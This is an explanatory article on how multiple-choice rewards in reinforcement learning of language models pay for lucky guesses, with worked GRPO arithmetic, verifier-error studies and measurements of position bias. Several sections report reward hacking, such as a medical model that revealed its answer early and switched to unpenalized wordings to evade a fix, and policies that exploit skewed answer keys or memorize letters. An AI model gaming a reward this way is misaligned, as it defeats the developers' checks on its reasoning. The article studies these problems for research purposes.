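# Rewards for multiple-choice tasks that do not pay for guessing

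## What is a multiple-choice reward, and what counts as guessing?

A multiple-choice question gives a problem and a short list of possible answers, one of them correct. The format is more than a century old. According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow and colleagues, 2023), a review of how examiners mark such questions, American schools adopted it to save the time that essay examinations took. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, value it for much the same reason, because a few lines of code can mark an answer. They use multiple-choice questions in benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for testing models, and in training. During training, a program gives each of the model's answers a number, called the reward, and the training process makes answers with high rewards more likely. The program checks only which option the model chose,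 so a model can earn the reward through bad reasoning or by guessing.

### Items, keys and scores

Test writers call one such question an item. Its stem is the text of the question, its options are the possible answers, and the wrong options are distractors. The key records which option is correct for each item. Take this one:

> Why do people on Earth always see nearly the same side of the Moon?
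>
> A. The Moon does not rotate.
>
> B. The Earth's shadow covers the other side.
>
> C. The Moon rotates once each time it orbits the Earth.
>
> D. The Moon has only one side.

The key lists C. Option A is a natural mistake, option B takes a little astronomy to reject, and option D takes almost none.

*Check The Scoreboard* (Balepur et al., 2026) defines a scoring scheme as a response mode (what the test-taker may answer) combined with a scoring rule (how many points each response earns). Benchmarks for language models mostly use the simplest scheme, number-right scoring. The test-taker picks one option and gets one point if it matches the key and zero otherwise, so the average score across items is accuracy. On the Moon item, C earns 1 point and the other three options earn 0.

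Other schemes let the test-taker abstain, so the scoring rule must assign a score to abstaining. Number-right scoring gives a blank 0, the same as an error, so a guess cannot lower the score and sometimes raises it.

How much it pays depends on the number of options. Kanzow and colleagues use a measure called the expected chance score, the average number of points per item for someone who knows nothing and guesses blindly. Under number-right scoring with *n* options it is 1/*n*: half a point with two options, a quarter of a point on the Moon item, a fifth with five options. For someone who knows a fraction *k* of the material and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is

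$$k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

An examinee who knows the answers to half of a set of five-option items and guesses on the rest averages 60%. Scores also vary by luck. On 100 four-option items, a blind guesser averages 25 correct answers with a standard deviation of about 4.3, and gets 30 or more right in roughly one attempt out of seven.

### How the reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. Here the policy is the language model, which maps a prompt to an answer. In each training step, the model produces answers, something scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

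For several years, the scorer was usually a second model trained to predict human preferences. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a function that checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In their runs, the function gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. It checked only the final answer, so the reward did not depend on how the policy reached it.

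Lambert and colleagues kept to mathematics and to instructions that a program can check. Multiple-choice questions were an obvious next source because examiners in many fields had already written thousands of them with answer keys. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 10,178 questions from medical licensing examinations. Their reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for output in the wrong format. Under that rule, a policy with no medical knowledge averages 0.2 on a five-option question if it picks any letter, but gets 0 if it gives a properly formatted "I don't know".

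Larger projects have also used the format. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model's training data included 22,000 science questions, each with four to eight options and a reward of 1 or 0. Blind guessing on these questions earns, on average, between an eighth and a quarter of the full reward. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes training on "a variety of difficult multiple choice datasets" in science and engineering. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reuses NVIDIA's data in its experiments, and multiple-choice items make up 160 of the 512 tasks in each of its two evaluation sets.

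The update step needs some way to decide which scores count as high. A widely used one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Older methods trained an extra model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in the original experiments, and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. If the answers in a group of size *G* earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer *i* is

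$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and std(*r*) is their standard deviation. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. Two further terms limit the size of each step and the drift away from a reference model.

Suppose the policy answers the Moon item eight times and picks C twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each C gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other six answers gets about −0.58. The update applies to everything the policy wrote in those answers, including any reasoning before the letter. If all eight answers had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the item in that round. *OR Else* (2026) notes more generally that the value of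 the signal depends on group size and on how much the rewards within the group vary.

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so if a group contains only right and wrong answers, rewards of 1 and 0 yield the same advantages as rewards of 1 and −1. A larger penalty for errors therefore changes the advantages only when some answers in the group receive a third reward value, as an abstention or a malformed answer might.

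### Four ways to score without the skill

The simplest way to earn points on the Moon item without knowing any astronomy is to pick a letter at random. Over many four-option items, this earns an average of 0.25 points per item, regardless of which letters are correct.

Always answering C also takes no knowledge of the questions, but its average reward is the share of items whose correct option is C. That is again 0.25 if the key is balanced, but 0.40 if C is correct for 40% of the items. A policy can learn such an imbalance from the rewards alone.

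A policy can also choose from the options without using the stem. Item writers tend to word the correct answer carefully, which often makes it the longest, and picking the longest option on the Moon item does give C. Researchers have found that models can beat chance on real benchmarks with the stem removed. That success may partly reflect knowledge, since someone who knows astronomy could also find C without the stem because it is the only true option. Distractors such as "The Moon's orbit is tilted", which is true but explains nothing about the side we see, would fix this flaw in the item.

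The remaining strategy is to eliminate weak distractors and guess among the other options. Eliminating D raises the chance of success from a quarter to a third, and eliminating B as well raises it to a half.

People disagree about whether this last strategy is guessing at all, and the answer affects what a designer should want a reward to do. To reject option B, a student has to know that the Earth's shadow reaches the Moon only during a lunar eclipse, and that it then falls on the side that faces us. A student who knows this and hesitates between A and C knows more than one who hesitates among all four. Kanzow and colleagues assume that most examinees have at least partial knowledge and usually answer by informed guessing, with some uncertainty left. They also report a long-standing complaint that the older penalty rules treat people as either fully informed or wholly ignorant. Some professions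 even need people who are good at elimination, and Balepur and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis by exclusion.

By contrast, a test-taker can reject option D without knowing any astronomy, just by sensing that it is filler the examiner added to reach four options. Eliminating D alone brings the same gain as eliminating B alone, and the score does not show which one the test-taker eliminated. Even when the elimination rests on real knowledge, the test-taker still chooses between the last two options at random, and under number-right scoring that choice determines whether the reward is 1 or 0.

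Number-right scoring rewards partial knowledge on average, since a student who can rule out B and D averages 0.5 per item of this kind, while a blind guesser averages 0.25. Balepur and colleagues object that it gives no credit for partial knowledge, which is true of any single answer but too strong as a statement about averages. The student's score on each item still depends on chance. An examiner can accept that randomness when adding up a hundred items, but in training, each random result feeds into an update.

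### A standard for resisting guesses

A reward resists guessing if no strategy that ignores the question's content scores higher, on average, than abstaining. If the scheme does not allow abstaining, the strategy's average score is compared with a fixed floor instead. Under number-right scoring, the natural floor is 1/*n*, because a policy that must answer averages that much by picking at random from the *n* options.

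A strategy "ignores the question's content" if it would make the same choice after someone swapped the stem for a different one. Picking at random, picking a favourite letter and picking the longest option all do this. So does striking out D, which looks absurd under any stem. Using knowledge of eclipses to strike out B as an explanation of why we see one side of the Moon depends on the question, so a reward may give credit for it without failing the standard. The astronomer who spots the only true sentence is an awkward case. The astronomer knows something, but a reward that gives credit for this choice still fails the standard, which seems right for an item that is supposed to test an explanation.

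Number-right scoring rewards guessing when abstention is allowed, since a blind guess on the Moon item earns 0.25 on average and declining earns 0. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on hard science benchmarks, describes a related incentive in training. When the reward depends only on the final answer, guessing a solution and then checking it "strictly dominates giving up". The paper offers this as a conjecture about why models take shortcuts and leaves the controlled experiment to others. The ranking of the two strategies doesn't depend on that experiment, because an attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than giving up, which always earns 0. Formula scoring, which subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, is the classic attempt to change that ranking.

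Without abstention, number-right scoring can meet the standard if the answer key is balanced and the options contain no clues to the correct answer. But the standard concerns averages. A policy that guesses blindly on a set of items that meets both conditions still gets some of them right, and GRPO gives those answers a positive advantage.

### Testing a model and training one

For a benchmark designer, guessing is mainly a problem of interpretation. The model under test is fixed and answers once, and the designer can allow for chance when reading the result. Kanzow and colleagues similarly recommend that examiners keep the simple rule of one point or none and account for the expected chance score when setting the pass mark. A flaw in the items may even do no harm if the tested models happen not to exploit it.

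A reward designer cannot rely on any of this. The update uses the reward directly, so there is no pass mark to adjust, and the policy adapts to the reward rule over thousands of rounds. If one behavior gets slightly more reward than the alternatives, training strengthens it, even if nobody intended it.

The medical experiment shows the process at small scale. Partway through training, the model of Zhang and colleagues began to give its chosen letter at the very start of the section meant for reasoning, and its reasoning became shorter. After the researchers added a penalty for this, the model switched to other wordings that the penalty did not cover and that revealed the answer just as early. Later in training, it put its step-by-step reasoning before the section meant for it. This does not prove that the model was guessing, since a model may also give an answer early when it can get it right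 without written reasoning. On health questions from a different benchmark, the model still scored about 8 percentage points higher than one trained directly on the correct answers.

Some designers have responded by dropping the multiple-choice format. *FEVO* (2025), a project to train models for financial reasoning, rewrote its multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones before reinforcement learning, citing reward hacking. The resulting training set has 32,000 questions, none of which list options.

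## What does a policy learn when lucky guesses are rewarded?

### Luck inside a group

Suppose a policy that knows no astronomy answers the Moon item eight times, picking a letter at random each time. GRPO changes the policy only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. All eight guesses miss with probability $0.75^8$, about 10%, and the chance that all eight hit is close to zero. The probability of a mixed group is therefore

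$$1 - 0.75^8 - 0.25^8 \approx 0.90$$

When a policy guesses blindly among four options, the update strengthens some guesses and weakens others in nine groups out of ten, although the policy had no basis for choosing between them. The figure is 99% with two options and 57% with ten. In groups of 64, the size in the original GRPO experiments, almost every set of blind four-option guesses includes both right and wrong answers.

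If the policy can neither solve a hard open-ended question nor guess the answer by chance, all eight answers earn 0 and the policy doesn't change. Adding options to the same question produces random updates, because some guesses are correct by luck. GRPO also gives each lucky guess more weight when fewer of the eight answers are correct, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A correct guess has an advantage of +1.73 when two of the eight answers are correct, and +2.65 when it is the only one.

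Lucky guesses also make the methods developers use to choose training questions less reliable. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a filter that drops questions the model always or never gets right. A four-option question on which the model guesses blindly would pass that filter nine times in ten. *Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) graded medical questions by having a model answer each one five times, and put only those it missed every time in the hardest of six levels. A model that guesses blindly among four options gets at least one of five attempts right 76% of the time, so most of the questions it knows nothing about would be placed in an easier level.

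### Why a lucky guess is a false positive

A verifier is the program that checks an answer during training, and a false positive is a bad answer that it accepts. Whether a lucky guess is a false positive depends on what the designer wants. If only the letter matters, the right letter is correct however the policy arrived at it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning.

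On that view, a multiple-choice verifier has an error rate that anyone can calculate. With *n* options it accepts 1/*n* of all blind guesses. If sound reasoning always leads to the right option, it earns 1, so the expected gap between reasoning and guessing is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The gap in expected reward between knowing the answer and guessing blindly is 0.5 with two options, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten, compared with 1 on an open-ended question that nobody can answer by luck. As the gap shrinks, the reward for a blind guess gets noisier. Its standard deviation is zero if guesses never succeed, 0.43 with four options and 0.5 with two.

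Real policies often guess better than blindly. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance of a correct answer after flawed reasoning as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here *λ* is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is the model's tendency to prefer the right option even when its reasoning is wrong. Weak distractors raise *s*. Adding options lowers the second term, but it lowers the first only if the new options are plausible.

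### Noise that slows learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what verifier errors do to GRPO. They follow the probability *p* that the policy gives a bad answer to a question. In the simplest version of their model, it changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards. *J* is the share of good answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of bad answers that it accepts. Everything else on the right is positive apart from the minus sign, so the sign of *J* sets the direction. When *J* is above zero, bad answers die out. When it is zero, the policy drifts, and when it is negative, training makes the policy worse.

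For blind guessing, *J* is 1 − 1/*n*, which is positive for any question with at least two options. On this theory, luck alone can slow training but not reverse it. Rad and colleagues estimate that training time grows roughly as 1/*J*, or a third more steps with four options and twice as many with two.

Because of the *σ* in the formula, lucky guesses reduce the advantage of sound reasoning most on questions where the policy has the most to learn. If a policy reasons soundly on half of its attempts and guesses blindly on the rest, the average advantage of sound reasoning over guessing in a large group is 2.0 on an open-ended question and about 1.5 on a four-option item. If it reasons soundly on only one attempt in ten, the figures are 3.3 and 1.6.

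Rad and colleagues tested their theory on Python programming, where they could flip the verdicts of the tests at chosen rates. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems before training. After two passes through the training problems, it did as follows:

| Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | *J* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
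| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The second row is closest to blind guessing on four options, where the verifier accepts 25% of guesses and rejects no good answers. The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 suggest that accepting bad answers does more harm than rejecting good ones. This is a problem for multiple choice, because lucky guesses are bad answers that the verifier accepts. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually match the clean one.

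Other experiments mostly show that models can still learn despite random reward errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also find that random errors lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training runs commonly have at least one of these, so errors that slow learning may also leave the final model weaker.

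### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Errors do more harm when the policy can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is good. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer that a policy can learn to produce, such as a keyword. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which the review describes, a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced real accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it offered too small an advantage. Blind guessing among four options works a quarter of the time, so a policy that can already solve most of its items should gain nothing by switching to guessing.

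Whether a lucky guess is random or systematic depends on the key. Suppose a policy ignores the questions and picks letter *j* with probability $\pi_j$, while a share $c_j$ of the items have *j* as the correct answer. If the update compares each reward with the policy's average, the mean push on letter *j* is proportional to

$$\pi_j\left(c_j - \sum_i \pi_i c_i\right)$$

When the key is balanced, every $c_j$ is the same and the bracket is zero for every letter, regardless of which letters the policy tends to pick. A lucky guess of C on one item raises the probability of C, and unlucky guesses of C on other items bring it back down. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, adds only a slight pull away from the letter the policy picks most often.

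Now suppose C is correct on 40% of the items and each other letter on 20%. For a policy that starts by guessing evenly, the expression gives +0.0375 for C and −0.0125 for each of the others. Training keeps raising the probability of C until the policy always answers C.

A policy with some knowledge has a better strategy than answering C everywhere. If it knows half the answers and answers C on the rest, it averages 0.70, compared with 0.625 if it guesses evenly on the rest. The position prior then affects only the items that the policy cannot solve, and a developer who looks at overall accuracy could easily mistake the extra 7.5 points for knowledge. Placing the correct answers at random removes this incentive.

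Even with a balanced answer key, the pushes toward different letters cancel only on average. Rad and colleagues compare the fluctuations to genetic drift, the random changes in gene frequency in a small population, and calculate that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size. A policy could therefore acquire a mild preference for a letter by accident.

Repeating items gives the policy another way to earn rewards without knowing the answers. If the options always appear in the same order, the answer to the Moon item is C on every pass through the data. The first lucky C raises the probability of C for that stem, and the same letter earns the reward again on the next pass. The policy can eventually earn the full reward on the item by associating a few words of the stem with a letter. Zhang and colleagues trained for ten passes over their medical questions. With five options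 per question, the answer key holds about three kilobytes of information, which is very little for a model with 3 billion parameters to memorize. Shuffling the options on every pass breaks the link between the stem and the letter, though the policy could still memorize the text of the correct option.

Policies seem to learn even the number of options in their training items. Guo and colleagues trained models on items with between two and ten options, and the models did best on tests with the same number of options as in training. The researchers suspect the models overfit to that number.

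### What happened in multiple-choice training

The best-known shortcut in this kind of training comes from the medical model of Zhang and colleagues, which learned to state its letter before giving any reasons. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody had observed this behavior in mathematics or programming. They suspect that the listed options cause it by greatly shrinking the space of possible answers. The reward allows the shortcut because an answer without reasoning gets the same reward if writing out the reasoning does not make the model more likely to pick the right letter.

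The researchers saw similar patterns in a model with 7 billion parameters. They also tried penalizing wrong answers, which slightly lowered accuracy and made the early answers more common. Unlike models trained on mathematics, theirs never began to check its own work, and its reasoning stayed much shorter. Another explanation they offer is that the medical questions may require less reasoning. They used an older method than GRPO, so the group arithmetic does not apply exactly, but a lucky guess still earned the full point.

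Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to repair the reward by adding two penalties:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{correct}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{early}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{outside}}$$

The first penalty uses a language model to measure how closely the reasoning section resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The second applies when the policy writes too many words before that section.

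The results depended on the model. For a Qwen model, the share of answers with either fault fell from 23% to 5% on questions like those in training, and from 45% to 20% on a different health benchmark. For a Llama model, it fell from 11% to 6% on questions like those in training but rose from 32% to 36% on the other benchmark, where accuracy also dropped from 20% to 15%. The experiment was small, with 1,000 training questions and 200 test questions from each benchmark. Bin Tarek and Beheshti also counted the faults with the same kind of detector that set the penalties, so if a model had learned to reveal its answer in words the detector missed, that fault would not have been counted.

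Neither penalty addresses guessing itself. A policy can avoid both by writing a paragraph of plausible filler in the right place and then picking one of four letters at random, which still earns an average reward of 0.25.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) ran a more exact test outside medicine. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, they had a model explain why a security program would allow or block a request. They could compute which features of the request determined each decision, so they could score the model's stated reasons exactly. When they rewarded only the choice between "allow" and "block", the model soon chose correctly in every sample, and 137 of 150 training steps carried no signal. Its score for citing the right reasons went from 0.73 to 0.71, a change within the margin of error. Training on the reasons raised the score to 0.87. Here, rewarding the choice alone left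 the model's reasoning about as good as before, because the model learned nothing more once its choices were right.

### Convert, discard or keep

Developers disagree about how to handle multiple-choice data. ByteDance rewrote such questions as fill-in-the-blank or short-answer problems for *Seed1.5-Thinking*, with the stated aim of ruling out guessing and testing reasoning better. *FEVO* did the same for finance. Guo and colleagues list Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the projects that discarded or converted their multiple-choice questions. They report that NVIDIA's Nemotron-CrossThink converted the questions that make sense without options and dropped those that do not, such as "Which of the following...".

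Converting the questions removes lucky guesses but introduces a judge's mistakes. A program can compare two letters, but if the Moon item has no options, a judge has to decide whether a free explanation of the Moon's rotation is right. ByteDance used a language model as the judge. Its first version was correct on 82.7% of 456 difficult cases that people had labeled. A later version that reasons before giving its verdict reached 99.3%, but used far more computing power. Guo and colleagues add that conversion discards the distractors, which experts wrote to catch particular misconceptions, and that rewriting can change what a question means.

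Liu and colleagues kept the answer options and got good results. Their model, AlphaMed, is the main evidence against the view that guessing ruins this kind of training. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by GRPO, sampling eight answers per question and giving each a reward of 1 or 0. Training on only 1,200 questions produced gains, including 15.5 percentage points on questions from US medical licensing exams and 8.8 on a much harder benchmark. The model also began to reason in numbered steps, although the reward covered only the final choice. Zhang and colleagues saw nearly the reverse. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues began with a model that could already follow instructions, while Zhang and colleagues began with a base model. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that a better-prepared model might avoid the problem.

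Liu and colleagues also got their weakest results from yes-or-no questions that a program had generated from research abstracts. Training on these questions brought little improvement after about 20 steps, and doubling their number left average accuracy at about 56%, whereas doubling the number of licensing questions raised it from 59.0% to 59.9%. The researchers attribute the weak results to noisy and uninformative questions. But yes-or-no questions are also the easiest to guess, and the comparison does not separate the effect of guessing from that of question quality.

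### How much damage does guessing do?

AlphaMed shows that a model can improve a great deal despite lucky rewards, but not how much more it would have improved without them. All six of its benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so some of the gain could come from skill with the format, such as eliminating weak options, which would not help a doctor who has no list to choose from.

A gain also doesn't prove that the rewards carried information. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a Qwen model trained on random rewards improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have already seen the benchmark, or the training method may amplify habits the model already had. Llama models trained on random rewards gained little or got worse, so this is less of a concern for AlphaMed than for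 the Qwen model of Zhang and colleagues.

Training logs cannot show how many rewarded answers were lucky guesses. A policy that reasons soundly on 40% of its four-option items and guesses blindly on the rest earns an average reward of 0.55, and 27% of its rewarded answers are lucky. A policy that reasons soundly on 55% and always gets the others wrong earns the same average, but none of its rewarded answers are lucky. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove more generally in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a complete record of the questions, answers, rewards and model parameters does not reveal which accepted answers are bad, because the verifier would have produced the same record either way. They also show that when bad answers make up a larger share of the accepted ones, those answers contribute more to the update, which can increase their share further.

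The proposed remedy is to audit a sample of the accepted answers with something other than the verifier, and to use the results to correct the training. For multiple choice, this means grading the reasoning behind the sampled correct answers.

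## How strongly do language models favour particular answer positions?

Many models favour certain answer letters or positions before reinforcement learning begins. If the correct answers appear more often under those letters or in those positions, the policy receives extra reward from the first step.

### Ways to measure a preference

The most direct test of position preference is to put the correct option of every item at A, record the model's accuracy, and repeat this for B, C and D. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies.

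Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and picks letter *j* with probability $\pi_j$ on the rest. If every correct answer is at *j*, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)\pi_j$, so the gap is

$$(1-k)(\pi_{\max} - \pi_{\min})$$

The gap therefore depends on how many questions the model can answer as well as on its position bias. If a model can answer 40% of the questions, and on the rest guesses A half the time and D a tenth of the time, its gap is 24 points. A model with the same bias that can answer 90% of the questions has a gap of 4 points.

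Testers can also count how often a model chooses each letter. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, so that each letter was correct 250 times. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C, choosing it 32.3% of the time and D 19.6%.

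Counting how often a model picks each letter is misleading if the correct answers are not spread evenly across the letters, so Zheng and colleagues relied mainly on recall. The recall of C is the share of items with correct answer C that the model answers correctly. They summarised the model's preference as the standard deviation of recall across the letters.

The flip rate is the share of answers that change when the options are shuffled. A model can have a high flip rate and no gap if shuffling changes its answers in no consistent direction.

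### Early findings

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) found InstructGPT and GPT-4 notably sensitive to option order in tests on five sets of questions. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models. On MMLU, LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. With the answers at A, it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was 14 points ahead on the original ordering. A version of Falcon-40B trained to follow instructions had the opposite preference, scoring 38.3% with the answers at A and 69.1% with them at D.

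Models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, often favoured different letters, but each model's preference was fairly similar across subjects. *SCOPE* (2025) likewise found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last.

Most of this research inferred a model's answer from the probability it gave each option letter as the first word of its response. *Look at the Text* (2024) questions that method because the answer a model writes out may be less sensitive to the order of the options. Its subtitle calls instruction-tuned models "more robust multiple choice selectors than you think".

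### Favorite letters and favorite places

The letter A normally labels the first option, so a model that favors A may be biased toward the letter or toward the first position. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answers in questions from Chilean teacher examinations and found that some models avoided D. They point out that this test cannot separate label bias from position bias.

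Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to separate label bias from position bias. In one, they shuffled the labels, for example into the order B, D, A, C, so that a preference for certain letters could only be label bias. In the other, they removed the labels and had the model give the text of its chosen option, which left only position bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the spread of recalls was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with no labels, so the model's preference was almost entirely for letters.

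LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, however, still had a pronounced bias towards certain positions after the labels were removed. Removing the labels slightly increased overall bias in two Llama 2 models on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that their label bias and position bias had been partly cancelling out.

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe. It treats the probability that a model gives to a letter as the product of two parts, a prior for the letter and a belief about the option shown there:

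$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter } i) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter } i) \times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{option at } i)$$

PriDe takes a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and asks each one in *n* rotated orders, so that every option appears once under every letter. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. The model's beliefs about the options add the same amount to every letter's average, so any difference between the averages comes from the prior. For the other 95% of the questions, PriDe asks once, divides each letter's probability by its prior and rescales the results to sum to 1.

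Suppose a model gives the four options of the Moon item probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.15, and so answers A. If its prior is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each other letter, the corrected probabilities are 0.25, 0.13, 0.44 and 0.19, and the answer becomes C. With four options, the whole procedure takes 15% more computation than asking every question once, and it needs no answer key. But it requires access to the letter probabilities and applies the same correction to every question.

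Some researchers have changed the model instead. Xue, Hu and colleagues found that the bias survives supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers (*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*). They attribute this to a weak association between each label and the content of its option. Choi, Xu and colleagues removed parameters that contribute to the bias, and separately tried adding an extra option to the list (*Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*).

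### Newer and larger models

The most detailed recent measurements come from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They ran the moving test on about 14,000 MMLU questions with eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). Like most researchers, they use "position bias" for the combined effect of an answer's letter and its place in the list.

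Each model answered in four ways: directly, directly after five solved examples, after a request to think step by step, and after five examples with written reasoning. The gaps, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
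| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B, so it must have got at least 56.9% of the questions right with the answer at A and wrong with the same answer at B. The five examples made its bias far worse and also widened the gaps for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if their correct answers are unevenly spread across the letters.

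Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but their figures support this mainly when the smallest model is compared with the rest. The other seven models have average gaps of 3.8 to 8.2 points across the four modes, and the mid-sized Qwen3-32B has the smallest. Larger models also tend to have to guess less often, which shrinks the gap even if their guesses are just as biased.

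Written reasoning had a clearer effect. Without examples, asking models to think step by step cut the average gap from about 8 points to 3.5, but DeepSeek-V3.2's gap grew from 1.6 to 3.4 points and GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6. With five examples, only GPT-5.2 had a larger gap with reasoning (8.1 points) than without (2.2).

Large gaps also remained outside English. Li and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, again asking the models to think step by step. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese and 3.6 in English. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and 2.9 in English, and Qwen3-30B reached 27.5 in Japanese. DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 3.4 or below in all five languages. The tests used 1,425 questions per language, so a difference of a point or two may be chance, but one of 20 points is not. A developer who checks for position bias only in English could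 miss most of it.

### Are thinking models immune?

Thinking models write a long chain of reasoning before every answer. Li and colleagues describe them as "nearly immune to position bias". If they are right, position bias would be less of a problem in reinforcement learning, which is commonly used to train such models.

The evidence that thinking modes reduce the gap on multiple-choice questions is thin. Li and colleagues tested two thinking models on them, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, both from the same company. DeepSeek-V4 already had a gap of only 1.5 points when asked to think step by step, so its thinking mode could not reduce it much. The evidence therefore comes mostly from DeepSeek-V3.2, whose gap started at 3.4 points.

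Results from other tasks are mixed. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gave models questions with several correct options and measured the spread of recall across the answer letters. The spread was 18.8 points for Claude 3.7 with thinking and 6.6 without, and 17.4 for DeepSeek-R1, another thinking model, but Gemini 2.5 with thinking had the lowest spread of all the models, at 4.8. Selecting every correct option is a different task, so these figures don't directly contradict the DeepSeek results, but they show that models can still favour particular letters when they think before answering.

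*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger counterexample. It tested four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on economic choices, and estimated their position bias with a statistical model in which zero means no bias. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimate for Llama 3.1 rose from 0.17 to 2.63. The estimate for Qwen3-8B went from 0.31 to −1.14, a larger bias in the opposite direction.

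Such choices reveal preferences and have no correct answer for reasoning to find, which may explain the conflict with the MMLU results. If reasoning reduces position bias mainly by solving questions, the bias should persist on questions that reasoning fails to solve. During training, a policy depends on luck to answer those questions correctly.

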